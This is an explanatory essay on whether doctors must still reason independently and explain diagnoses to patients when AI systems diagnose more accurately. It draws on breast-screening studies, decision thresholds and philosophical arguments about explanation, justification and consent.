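# Must Doctors Still Reason and Explain When AI Diagnoses Better?

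## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform doctors on many tests of medical diagnosis, meaning that they are right more often than the doctors they are compared with, on a particular set of cases and by a particular measure. Philosophers, clinicians and regulators therefore disagree about whether doctors must still meet two requirements that medicine used to take for granted. The first is that doctors form an independent diagnostic judgement, which means drawing their own conclusion from the evidence instead of adopting the machine's answer. The second is that they can give the patient the reasons for that judgement.

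Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram, a breast X-ray used to screen for cancer before it causes symptoms. The doctor reads the images as normal. An AI system with a better record of finding cancers draws a small rectangle on one image and recommends calling her back for tests. She learns of the disagreement and asks the doctor to explain it. The doctor can say that the images looked normal because they showed no lump, no suspicious calcium deposits and no change since her last screen. To explain the AI's reading, the doctor can only point to the rectangle and report how often the system has been right about other women.

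The woman is invented, but disagreements like hers are common. Britain's National Health Service has two people read each mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google system, using past NHS mammograms of 50,000 women. Pairs of specialists then settled the cases that needed a further decision. They overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer; in 80 of these women, the cancer had been found only later, between screens or at the next one. They also rightly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. The researchers list possible causes of the 93 mistakes, including that readers saw no change from earlier images, which the system does not analyse, and that readers perhaps could not see why it recommended a recall.

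### How doctors reach a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The doctor gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and gathers more information until the diagnosis explains the findings well enough to act on.

Much of the interpreting is recognition. Doctors store what they know of a disease in "illness scripts", mental outlines of what it looks like, who gets it and how it progresses. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes how early cues call up one or more scripts, which create expectations, and the doctor judges how well the patient fits them. In an article carried by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, gives the example of pneumonia, whose script combines fever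 with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray. If a single script fits closely, the doctor may make the diagnosis at once, as when recognizing Lyme disease from a bull's-eye rash.

If several diseases fit, the doctor lists the candidates, called the differential diagnosis, and considers what else should be true of a patient who had each one. Test results then raise or lower the probability of each candidate. Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to update these probabilities, by combining how common the disease is with how reliable the test is. Few doctors do the calculation, but its logic guards against the known mistake of ignoring how rare a disease is. For example, a patient with headaches, sweating and a racing heart fits the textbook description of a tumour called pheochromocytoma so well that a doctor can easily forget that the tumour is rare.

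Deciding what to do next is a different task from diagnosis. *Management Reasoning* (2019) treats diagnosis as classification, which is usually right or wrong, and management as negotiating a plan when several may be reasonable. A patient's preferences should not influence the diagnosis, but they nearly always bear on the plan. Parsons describes two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One cannot bear to live with an untreated tumour and chooses treatment; the other has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat, and his doctor recommends monitoring. Treatment also doesn't have to wait for certainty. The National Academies cite a 90-year-old lawyer whose specialists were comfortable treating a new lump in the lung as cancer without a biopsy, because the biopsy was dangerous and cancer was likely.

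Reading a mammogram falls between the two tasks. "Abnormal" here means suspicious enough to justify calling a woman back, and somebody has to choose how suspicious that is. In the Google system, that choice is a numerical threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy women, so a disagreement between doctor and machine may be partly about how much suspicion justifies a recall.

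### What it means to be right more often

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all cases that a reader gets right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared the same Google system with the first human reader. The table applies their rates to 100,000 women, of whom 1,725 have a cancer that is found within 39 months, and adds an imaginary reader who never recalls anyone.

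| | First human reader | AI | Reader who recalls nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged (of 1,725) | 754 | 933 | 0 |
| Women without cancer cleared (of 98,275) | about 93,560 | about 92,670 | 98,275 |
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 93.6% | 98.3% |

The sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers found up to three years after the scan. On these figures, the system flags 179 more women with cancer than the doctor does, but it also raises nearly 900 more false alarms, and its accuracy is slightly lower. The reader who recalls nobody has the highest accuracy but finds no cancers, because when a disease is rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a reader correctly clears healthy people. The "better record" in the opening case therefore means higher sensitivity at nearly equal specificity.

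The same figures show what a flag is worth. Before the scan, a woman's chance of having such a cancer is about 1.7%. Bayes' theorem gives the chance after a flag from the AI:

(0.541 × 0.017) ÷ (0.541 × 0.017 + 0.057 × 0.983) ≈ 0.14

Six out of seven flagged women do not have cancer. The doctor's normal reading should lower the 14%, but the amount depends on how often the doctor and the system miss the same cancers, which cannot be calculated from their separate sensitivities.

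When a system has to name a disease rather than just flag one, researchers often report top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the system's list. A system that puts the right disease first in 50 cases out of 100, and somewhere in its first five in 80, has a top-1 accuracy of 50% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%. The top-5 figure is less impressive than it looks, because someone still has to pick the right disease out of the five.

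### Opaque systems and systems that write out their reasoning

An AI is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the system's internal settings. Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why those settings turn a given input into a given output, typically because there are far too many settings. Inference opacity is the relevant kind when a patient asks why the AI made a particular diagnosis.

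Some image classifiers return only a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The mammography system returns a decision and draws rectangles around suspicious areas. It also computes a score for each rectangle, but the readers in Warren and colleagues' study did not see the scores. The lack of an explanation caused a practical problem for Kelly and colleagues, because the screening service's software required an "assessment reason" for every recall and the AI supplied none. Developers can add a heat map, which colours each part of an image according to the importance the system assigned to it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* calls this the prototypical explanation in the field. A heat map shows the doctor where to look, but not what is suspicious about that spot.

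A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can write out a chain of reasoning along with its answer. Given a description of a patient, it may write that the fever and the cloudy patch point to pneumonia and that the absence of leg swelling makes a blood clot less likely. A doctor can check each of these steps against the patient, which isn't possible when the system gives only a label. But the network that generates the text is opaque, and the reasoning it writes may not match the process that produced the answer. An explanation that does match is called faithful. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that clinicians who mistake this written reasoning for the real reasons behind an answer may believe they understand the tool when they do not.

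Doctors are not fully transparent either. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) draw on Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that people know more than they can put into words. They regard a clinical note as a compressed and selective version of the doctor's thinking. Even a doctor's later account may leave part of that thinking out.

### Two kinds of reason, and several meanings of "why"

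Philosophers distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. But a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which explains her act but does not justify it.

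Conclusions work the same way. An explanatory reason is what actually led a person or a system to a conclusion, while a justifying reason is a consideration that supports the conclusion, whether or not it led anyone there. For example, a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on the chest X-ray support a diagnosis of pneumonia. But a tired doctor might diagnose pneumonia because the last four patients had it, and an image classifier might do so because of a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its films. The diagnosis could still be right, and the patient's symptoms and X-ray would still support it, even though they didn't lead to it.

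Something close to this happened in the mammography study. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women whom the specialists wrongly cleared. For 36 of those 84, the system had correctly recommended a recall without marking the cancer in the right place. A specialist who cleared one of these women after finding nothing inside the rectangle had judged the offered reason soundly but reached the wrong conclusion about her.

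*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) holds that what matters to patients is whether a treatment is justified, and that evidence of benefit can justify it even when nobody knows how it works. People who want a doctor to understand how the machine reached its diagnosis are asking for explanatory reasons as well. The two sides can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether a doctor may rely on it.

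"Why?" can also be a question about the disease. Maung (2016), in *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses*, points out that the doctor infers the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and test results, and the diagnosis then explains them. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* also separates explaining a disorder in general from explaining one patient's symptoms. For pneumonia, the general explanation is that an infection inflames the lung and fills its air sacs with fluid. In this patient, that explains the cough and the patch on the X-ray. The doctor can tell the patient this no matter who or what made the diagnosis, provided it is correct. But if the system is opaque, the doctor can't explain how it got from the X-ray to "pneumonia". The doctor can tell the woman with the mammogram less, because she has no symptoms for a disease to explain and her question is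 entirely about how the reading came about.

### Three strands in the case for human reasoning

The argument for keeping doctors' own reasoning combines claims about accuracy, duty and medicine as an institution. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* gives a hypothetical example that can illustrate all three. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department tired and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and senior review is delayed. Hours later she is in septic shock. She had been taking beta-blockers, which lower the heart rate, and the system weighted heart rate heavily.

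In the argument from accuracy, the problem is that nobody caught the error. A doctor who knew about the tablets and thought the case through might have distrusted the reassuring pulse. The underlying claim is that doctors who check the machine remove more errors than they add. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, denies this.

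The duty strand concerns what doctors can tell the woman afterwards. In the example, the clinicians cannot work out why the system discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model weighs its inputs. If doctors owe patients reasons that they themselves understand, they have failed her, even if the system caught more sepsis overall than any doctor could.

The institutional strand of the argument is that medicine as a whole, not just the single patient, needs people who can still judge a case and answer for what happens to it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* ties trust and accountability to human beings, since a tool cannot meaningfully betray anyone. It also lists deskilling, the loss of abilities that doctors stop using, among the dangers of AI.

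A finding that AI is more accurate directly weakens the accuracy strand, because it removes the presumption that the doctor is more likely to be right when the two disagree. A less accurate doctor can still catch errors, however, if the two go wrong on different patients. The duty strand does not depend on who is right more often, although after such a finding, insisting on a doctor's own reasons may mean accepting more wrong diagnoses. The effect on the institutional strand depends largely on why skilled people are kept. Their value as a reserve for when the machine fails falls as failures become rarer, but a lower error rate does not reduce the need for somebody to answer for the decision.

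## Arguments that a doctor must be able to give reasons

An argument from duty can grant that an AI is accurate and still conclude that doctors should not rely on it. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, makes such an argument in four steps:

1. Doctors owe their patients care that is effective and that respects their dignity and autonomy.
2. To give such care, a doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis or the recommended treatment.
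3. A doctor who takes a diagnosis or recommendation from an opaque AI cannot explain it, and neither can the AI.
4. Doctors should therefore not rely on opaque AI.

Chan, a philosopher, takes the first step from the American Medical Association's code of ethics and calls the second the Core Claim. The conclusion has two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque AI as a "co-pilot", meaning that she can confirm its answer independently. She may also use it for a patient whose outlook is so poor that there is little to lose, provided the patient consents.

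### Why good care might require explanation

Chan defends the Core Claim partly by predicting how patients will behave. Some patients refuse to believe a frightening diagnosis because they know too little about it, and a doctor who can explain it may persuade them to accept treatment. Patients also give up treatments with unpleasant side effects, and Chan expects them to persevere more often if they understand why the doctor chose the treatment. He cites evidence that answering all of a patient's questions predicts whether the patient will keep to the treatment.

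That evidence is indirect. A patient may ask what the disease is, what the tablets do and what will happen next, and a doctor can answer these questions even if an AI made the diagnosis. Any gain from explanation must also be weighed against the gain from a more accurate diagnosis. Suppose a doctor who explains everything is right about 80 patients in 100, and 90% of patients follow the treatment. An opaque AI is right about 90, but only 80% follow it. Either way, 72 patients get the right treatment and take it. If the AI were slightly more accurate, or its patients slightly more likely to follow the treatment, relying on it would be more effective.

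The other two grounds are moral. Chan holds that a patient keeps some dignity if she understands how the doctor arrived at bad news and if her questions get informative answers. He also argues that she can't give informed consent to a treatment without knowing why it suits her better than the alternatives, a worry that the philosophers Bjerring and Busch had already raised. Both grounds would hold even if explanations made no difference to anyone's health. But the consent argument depends on the factual assumption that patients need the rationale as well as the risks and benefits. Chan accepts that a doctor could still describe the side effects of each treatment on the AI's list.

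Chan does not regard explanation as an absolute duty and makes an exception for desperate patients, because the likely benefit to them is much greater than the loss. But patients with ordinary illnesses can also gain a great deal from a correct diagnosis, and Chan does not say how large the gain must be to justify an exception for them too.

The argument also works only if "explain" means the same thing in the second and third steps. A patient who doubts that she has lung cancer needs to see the shadow on the scan and hear what the biopsy found. These are justifying reasons, and a doctor can give them even if an opaque AI was the first to suggest cancer. The doctor cannot give the AI's explanatory reasons, because nobody can follow how it got from the scan to its answer. The Core Claim is most plausible when it is about justifying reasons, but the third step is clearly true only of explanatory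 ones. Chan can fairly reply that a doctor who can point to a scan and a biopsy has confirmed the AI's answer, and so falls under the co-pilot exception. But this reply limits the argument to cases in which the doctor can find no good reasons of her own for the AI's answer.

### What the co-pilot condition costs

Chan compares the permitted use to a spellchecker, which marks a mistake the writer missed but recognises at once. Similarly, a doctor may be puzzled by a patient's exhaustion until an AI suggests Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. She then remembers the patient's darkened skin and low blood sodium, which fit the diagnosis. If she can't see why the AI might be right, Chan advises her to consult a colleague. If she is still unconvinced, she may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient decide.

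The condition works well when the AI detects something that the doctor overlooked but can recognize. It rules out relying on the AI when the evidence is a kind doctors can't interpret, which is where the AI can add the most. Chan himself says that opaque systems are attractive because they can find solutions that a doctor could not know or look up.

Chan's rule reduces the number of correct diagnoses when the doctor fails to recognize enough of the cases that only the AI gets right. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the doctor and the AI are both right about 75, only the AI is right about 15, only the doctor is right about 5, and both are wrong about the other 5. The AI alone gets 90 right. A doctor who follows the rule, and never gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, gets the 75 and her own 5 right. To match the AI, she must also recognize that it is right in 10 of the 15 cases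 that she got wrong and it got right. If she recognizes only 6, she gets 86 right, four fewer than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, the doctor has fewer errors to catch, so she can reject fewer correct AI answers before she does worse than the AI alone.

The specialists in Warren and colleagues' mammography study worked under a similar rule, since they could overrule the AI when its flag did not convince them. For each woman with cancer whom they wrongly cleared, they spared about 25 healthy women a recall. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall.

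In diagnosis, however, a doctor can often confirm an answer by ordering a test. If an AI flags a woman for recall and a biopsy finds cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis completely by describing the cells. Only the decision to recall her remains unexplained. Chan's rule therefore does little harm if it applies only to the final diagnosis and a good test exists. It does much more harm if it also applies to the decision to test, or if the test is dangerous, as a biopsy was for the 90-year-old lawyer with a lump in his lung.

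### Justifying a decision to the patient

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) assume that an AI can be reliable about the facts and ask what a patient would still be missing. They distinguish three senses of justification. A belief has epistemic justification if a reliable method produced it or the evidence supports it. A medical decision has normative justification to the extent that it fits the patient's values and priorities. Interpersonal justification is one person explaining to another why the considerations in favour of a belief or decision support it.

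Their main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an opaque algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of longer life. The algorithm is designed to maximize quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Bob can't say why it recommends palliative care for Alice, but he knows that its advice leads to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement, so he follows it.

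Bob could be wrong to ignore the algorithm just because its goal is not Alice's. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would make her so ill that she would no longer want it, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. In either case, palliative care could be right for her by her own standards. Neither of them knows the grounds for the recommendation, so accepting or rejecting it automatically risks imposing a choice that does not fit her values.

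However, Alice's problem has a simpler solution than giving her a full set of reasons. She most needs to know how long she would probably live with chemotherapy and how ill it would make her. An opaque system could predict both, and she could then decide for herself. Chan anticipates this proposal and objects that patients differ in what they need to know, since one may care most about pain and another about mental clarity or sexual function. That is a good reason to let patients ask for different predictions, but it doesn't show that they need to know how the system makes those predictions.

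Muralidharan and colleagues give a second example, which is harder to answer with better predictions. A doctor recommends a treatment without discussing it and tells the patient to trust him, because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. If he is right, the decision fits her values. She also has good grounds for believing that it does, so the decision is justified in the first two senses. They still call it authoritarian, because the doctor has taken over a decision about her body that belongs to her. Unless he explains how the treatment serves her priorities, she can only comply or refuse, and has nothing to think through for herself.

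Letting the patient choose between the doctor's reasoned opinion and the AI's better record does not fully solve the problem either. In the blog post *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu point out that an unconscious patient can't choose, and that it makes no sense to ask patients when a hospital must decide which of two patients to treat. Even patients who can choose may find it hard to judge how much a new system's record should count.

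The argument for justifying decisions to patients is therefore strong for treatment, but much of it doesn't apply to diagnosis. A patient has authority over what happens to her body, but whether a tumour is malignant isn't anyone's decision. A doctor who says "trust me, it's cancer" may be unkind, but he hasn't taken a decision away from her. Nor does a diagnosis have to fit her values to be correct. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the proposal to use AI only for the medical facts, and reply that systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology already recommend treatments. They add that somebody should probably also understand why a factual conclusion meets the relevant standards, but they leave open who that should be and how much it matters.

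They also don't require the patient's reasons to match the algorithm's. They propose that a second AI write a justification for the first one's recommendation, which the doctor checks against medical knowledge and the patient compares with her priorities. If Alice reads that chemotherapy would give her only six more months, she can answer that six months is all she wants. A doctor could meet this demand for reasons without having reached the recommendation independently.

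### When the same probability supports different treatments

The separation between facts and values has a standard mathematical form. Doctors often must decide on treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* divides this decision into estimating the probability of disease and weighing the benefits of treatment against its harms. The rule for combining the two goes back to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits that paper with bringing the idea of a threshold into medicine.

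Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = H ÷ (H + B)

Treatment is the better choice when the chance of disease is above this threshold, and otherwise the doctor should hold back. Suppose an AI estimates that two patients each have a 30% chance of a disease. The drug for it can leave the fingertips numb. The first patient would find this a nuisance, but the second is a violinist, so needless treatment would be three times as bad for her.

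| | First patient | Violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of needless treatment (H) | 1 | 3 |
| Benefit if ill (B) | 4 | 4 |
| Threshold | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 | 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43 |
| AI's estimate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected gain from treating | 1.2 − 0.7 = +0.5 | 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9 |
| Better choice | Treat | Do not treat |

In practice, B would be lower for the violinist too, because the numbness would trouble her even if she were ill. That would raise her threshold further.

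Diseases differ in the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lump in the lung. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that the lump is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The example proves that even a perfect probability estimate can't settle what to do, because somebody has to supply H and B. The patient usually knows best how much a side effect would matter to her. Values also affect whether to announce a diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold to decisions such as telling a patient that she has an untreatable disease. The probability that justifies telling her may differ from the one that justifies another test.

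But none of this bears on who should estimate p. If the doctor puts the chance at 15%, which is below the first patient's threshold, she will leave him untreated even if she understands his values perfectly. If the AI's 30% is correct, that decision has an expected loss of 0.5. The example does count against systems that report only "disease" or "no disease", because their developers have chosen one threshold for everybody. These systems should report a probability instead, which doesn't require the doctor to form her own.

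### Learning from the machine's reasons

Reasons may also be useful to the doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who prefers one treatment while a transparent AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain genetic disease, and changes her mind. If the AI had been opaque and she had deferred to it, this patient would have done equally well, but the doctor would have learned nothing to use with later patients.

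They also give the real example of an AI that predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest in patients whose blood was being circulated and oxygenated by a machine outside the body. The AI gave weight to creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing patients for this treatment.

Lim and colleagues claim only that the chance to learn is a reason to prefer transparent systems. They say a hospital must weigh this benefit against any loss of accuracy, and that it counts for less in an emergency, when there is no time to study an explanation.

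However, people may learn nothing from an AI's actual reasons. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends palliative care for a man called Hal largely because he plays badminton. Hal can't tell whether playing badminton indicates something relevant or the link is an accident of the training data. Lim and colleagues reply that his doctor might take badminton as a sign of an active life and ask him about that. Asking might well start a useful conversation, but the doctor would be guessing at what the algorithm had detected.

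The most serious objection is that a doctor's first duty is to the patient in front of her. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from a less accurate system is harmed so that doctors can learn to treat other people. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that hospitals decide which tools doctors have, and that opaque tools may be harmful in the long run if they stop doctors from learning. This is a reasonable point about institutions, and its strength depends partly on whether doctors who use AI lose skill. But it does not show that every doctor needs reasons for every diagnosis. In the creatinine example, researchers studied the model and passed on what they found as a score.

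The same blog post also argues that understanding helps a doctor stay reliable when something unexpected happens. It describes an algorithm that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia and therefore recommended less aggressive treatment. They had survived more often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who saw the reason for the recommendation could have spotted the mistake. This is an argument about accuracy, since it assumes that doctors will be right in some situations where the AI is wrong. It weakens as developers test their systems on more kinds of patients and in more unusual conditions.

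### Empathy as a source of knowledge

Another argument is that doctors know something about patients that an AI cannot. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* grants that a system may not need empathy to predict diseases accurately. But a useful diagnosis also requires someone to decide which diseases to consider and which to investigate first, based on how bad each possible mistake would be for the patient. For example, a doctor may rule out a heart attack before considering a panic attack, even though the panic attack is more likely. According to the paper, doctors judge such risks by imagining the situation from the patient's perspective, drawing on their own experience of fear, confusion and hope, which an AI lacks. The paper concludes that doctors should use AI only for narrow tasks under close supervision, even after the technology has proved reliable.

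The weak point is the inference that because doctors learn what matters to patients through empathy, anyone or anything else must learn it that way too. Nobody needs to feel a patient's fear to know that missing a heart attack is worse than missing a panic attack. An AI can ask about more personal matters, such as the violinist's fingers. The paper replies that an AI is unlikely to know when to ask or to interpret the answer properly, but it admits that it hasn't proved empathy is the only way to learn what matters to patients. Its claim is therefore a prediction about how well an AI would perform. The argument would fail if an AI's choice of what to investigate led to better outcomes by patients' own standards.

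Empathy may also affect what evidence a doctor has to reason from. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) cites studies in which patients at first only hinted at their worries, and said more if the doctor seemed to respond to the emotion. What patients hold back can change the diagnosis, such as whether a patient was exhausted first and became depressed when she could not work, or was depressed first and then lost her energy.

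This is a good reason to have an attentive person take the history, but that person does not have to work out the diagnosis. A nurse could listen to the patient and give the full story to an AI. Montemayor and colleagues say that their argument is about patient care, not diagnostics, where they expect AI to be very useful.

The listener also may not have to be human. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* reports that raters found AI replies more empathic than those of health professionals in 13 of 15 studies. The studies compared only written replies, and none measured harm to patients. Such ratings would not persuade Montemayor and colleagues, who consider simulated empathy manipulative because it prompts the patient to respond as if somebody shared her feelings. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* counters that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings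 and communicating that understanding, which an AI could plausibly do. If patients confide in a machine that seems to understand them, the diagnosis will rest on the same evidence as if they had confided in a person, and the remaining objection is that the machine has misled them.

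## Whether the duty to explain can be met by other means

A doctor who can't say how an opaque AI reached its diagnosis may still be able to give the patient something that serves the same purpose as an explanation, depending on what that purpose is. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define an answer as explainable to someone to the extent that they can get the information they need to draw the conclusions that matter for their purpose. For example, a man may understand his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to fix it when it breaks.

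They mention a hospital that built an AI tool to detect sepsis. Its clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. The clinicians did not care what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

### What explanations are for

Patients and doctors use explanations for at least five purposes: consent, catching errors, contesting a decision, learning and respect.

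To consent to a treatment, a patient has to know what she is agreeing to. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many countries require doctors to disclose the risks and benefits of a treatment and its alternatives, but not how the treatment works. When AI is involved, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, also want doctors to explain at least what information the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can explain all of this even if the system is opaque.

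An explanation helps catch errors only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. A general description of the system isn't enough for this. Amann and colleagues compare AI with laboratory tests, where doctors know which chemical reactions produce the results but can't explain why a particular patient's result came out as it did.

A patient who contests a decision needs a claim she can dispute and a person who can change the decision. She can dispute "The biopsy shows cancer cells" by having another pathologist look at the slide. "The system rates you as low risk" gives her much less to dispute, although she can check whether somebody entered her data correctly.

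Learning requires reasons that also apply to the next patient. Respect is harder to define, but it includes taking a patient's questions seriously. Chan quotes researchers who say that patients trust a doctor who admits not knowing the answer and promises to look into it more than one who dismisses the question. Admitting that nobody knows the answer can therefore show respect too, though a promise to look into it means little if nobody can find out.

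Explaining a diagnosis becomes less important for catching errors as the AI gets more accurate, but patients still have just as strong a claim to informed consent and honest answers.

### Evidence that the system is usually right

Chan thinks the best objection to his own argument comes from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for decades although researchers still can't explain its effect. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough. London argues that the same standard should apply to an opaque AI. He says researchers should validate it by measuring how often it is right on cases with known answers that were not in its training data, and doctors should use it only for the task it was validated on.

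London also argues that insisting on explanations can harm patients. Structural engineers can explain their decisions because they understand the forces on a bridge almost completely. Doctors understand the body much less well, so a convincing explanation may be false. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed it made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A hospital that chooses a less accurate AI because its reasoning is easier to follow may therefore get both more wrong diagnoses and unreliable explanations.

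Chan replies that lithium is a bad comparison. A doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how it works, but she does know the main facts behind her decision, namely that her patient has an unstable mood and that lithium helped a certain share of the people who took it in trials. She can also look up the trial participants' ages and sexes. If an opaque AI recommends a treatment, she may learn only how likely it is to work, and she can't tell which facts about her patient affected the recommendation.

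This reply correctly separates not knowing how a treatment works from not knowing why to choose it. Nobody can say why lithium works, but a doctor can say why she chose it for this patient. The example therefore shows that doctors don't need to know a treatment's mechanism, but not that they can do without reasons for choosing it.

However, the doctor knows less about lithium than Chan suggests. A trial shows what share of a group a drug helped, but usually not which characteristics made it work for those people. The doctor uses the trial by checking that her patient resembles the participants. As *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out, she can make the same check with an opaque AI by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. Chan objects that the doctor still wouldn't know whether the system gave any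 weight to the patient's age or ethnicity. But researchers can measure how often the system is right about people of that age and ethnicity without knowing whether it gives those characteristics any weight.

The reply is more convincing when the AI's answer is unusual. Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients and is right about 900. For 950 of them it names a disease that the doctors had also considered, and it is right 880 times. For the other 50 it names a disease that nobody had considered, and it is right only 20 times. A doctor who relies on the overall figure of 90% will trust these surprising answers far too much, since only 40% of them are right. Researchers can correct this without explaining how the system works, by reporting its accuracy on surprising answers separately. But they won't have enough cases to do this for very rare situations.

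*Ethics of AI in Medicine* supports London's side with a comparison to a hammer, since people ask whether somebody did a good job with it, not how it works. But it also says that knowing how something works helps predict when it will work, which is a reason to want explanations as a way to catch errors. And it doesn't treat a good record as enough to justify a treatment, which must also serve values the patient endorses. Julian Savulescu, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the paper by Muralidharan and colleagues, which argues that good grounds for trusting a doctor's advice are not enough to justify it to the patient.

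In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) accepts that an AI's good record can sometimes justify deferring to it, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque AI ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can describe the side effects but can't say why this treatment is more likely to have good results than the others. She needs more than a ranking, but, as in Alice's case, predictions of survival and recurrence under each treatment would give her most of what she needs to choose.

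Savulescu's distinction also appears in policy advice. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) recommend that when nobody can explain an AI tool, regulators in Singapore should be able to judge it by whether doctors can justify relying on it. They limit this proposal to patients' trust and experience, because explanations also help people audit a system, analyse its errors, contest its decisions and hold somebody legally accountable.

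### An account of how people tested and monitor the system

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors need more than an accuracy score to rely on a system. They propose an "institutional explanation", which covers what the designers wanted the system to do, which patients' data they used, how doctors contributed, how well it works in real clinics and how often someone will recheck it. For example, a doctor may know that a system for detecting skin cancer compares images of skin and that its developers trained it mostly on images of light-skinned people. She then knows roughly what it does and why she should be more careful with dark-skinned patients, even if she can't explain any single answer it gives.

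An accuracy score can leave out how well a system works in clinics. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photographs, but many photographs taken in clinics were blurred or off-centre, and the system often couldn't read them. This also weakens London's comparison with drugs, because a drug's effect usually carries over from one hospital to another better than an AI's accuracy does.

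Evidence about a system can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were about as risky. Eight months later, the algorithm was the same but the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had changed, so the original justification no longer held.

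Theunissen and Browning also reinterpret the pneumonia algorithm that rated people with asthma as low-risk. London had pointed out that its predictions were correct given the aggressive treatment these patients usually received. They add that a list of the most important factors would not have cleared up the doctors' confusion. The list would correctly have put asthma near the top, but it would not have included "aggressive treatment", because that consists of many small interventions. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed the usual care. This is a good argument for institutional explanation. Researchers can also easily find the pattern without examining the system's internal workings, by comparing its predictions for patients with and without asthma.

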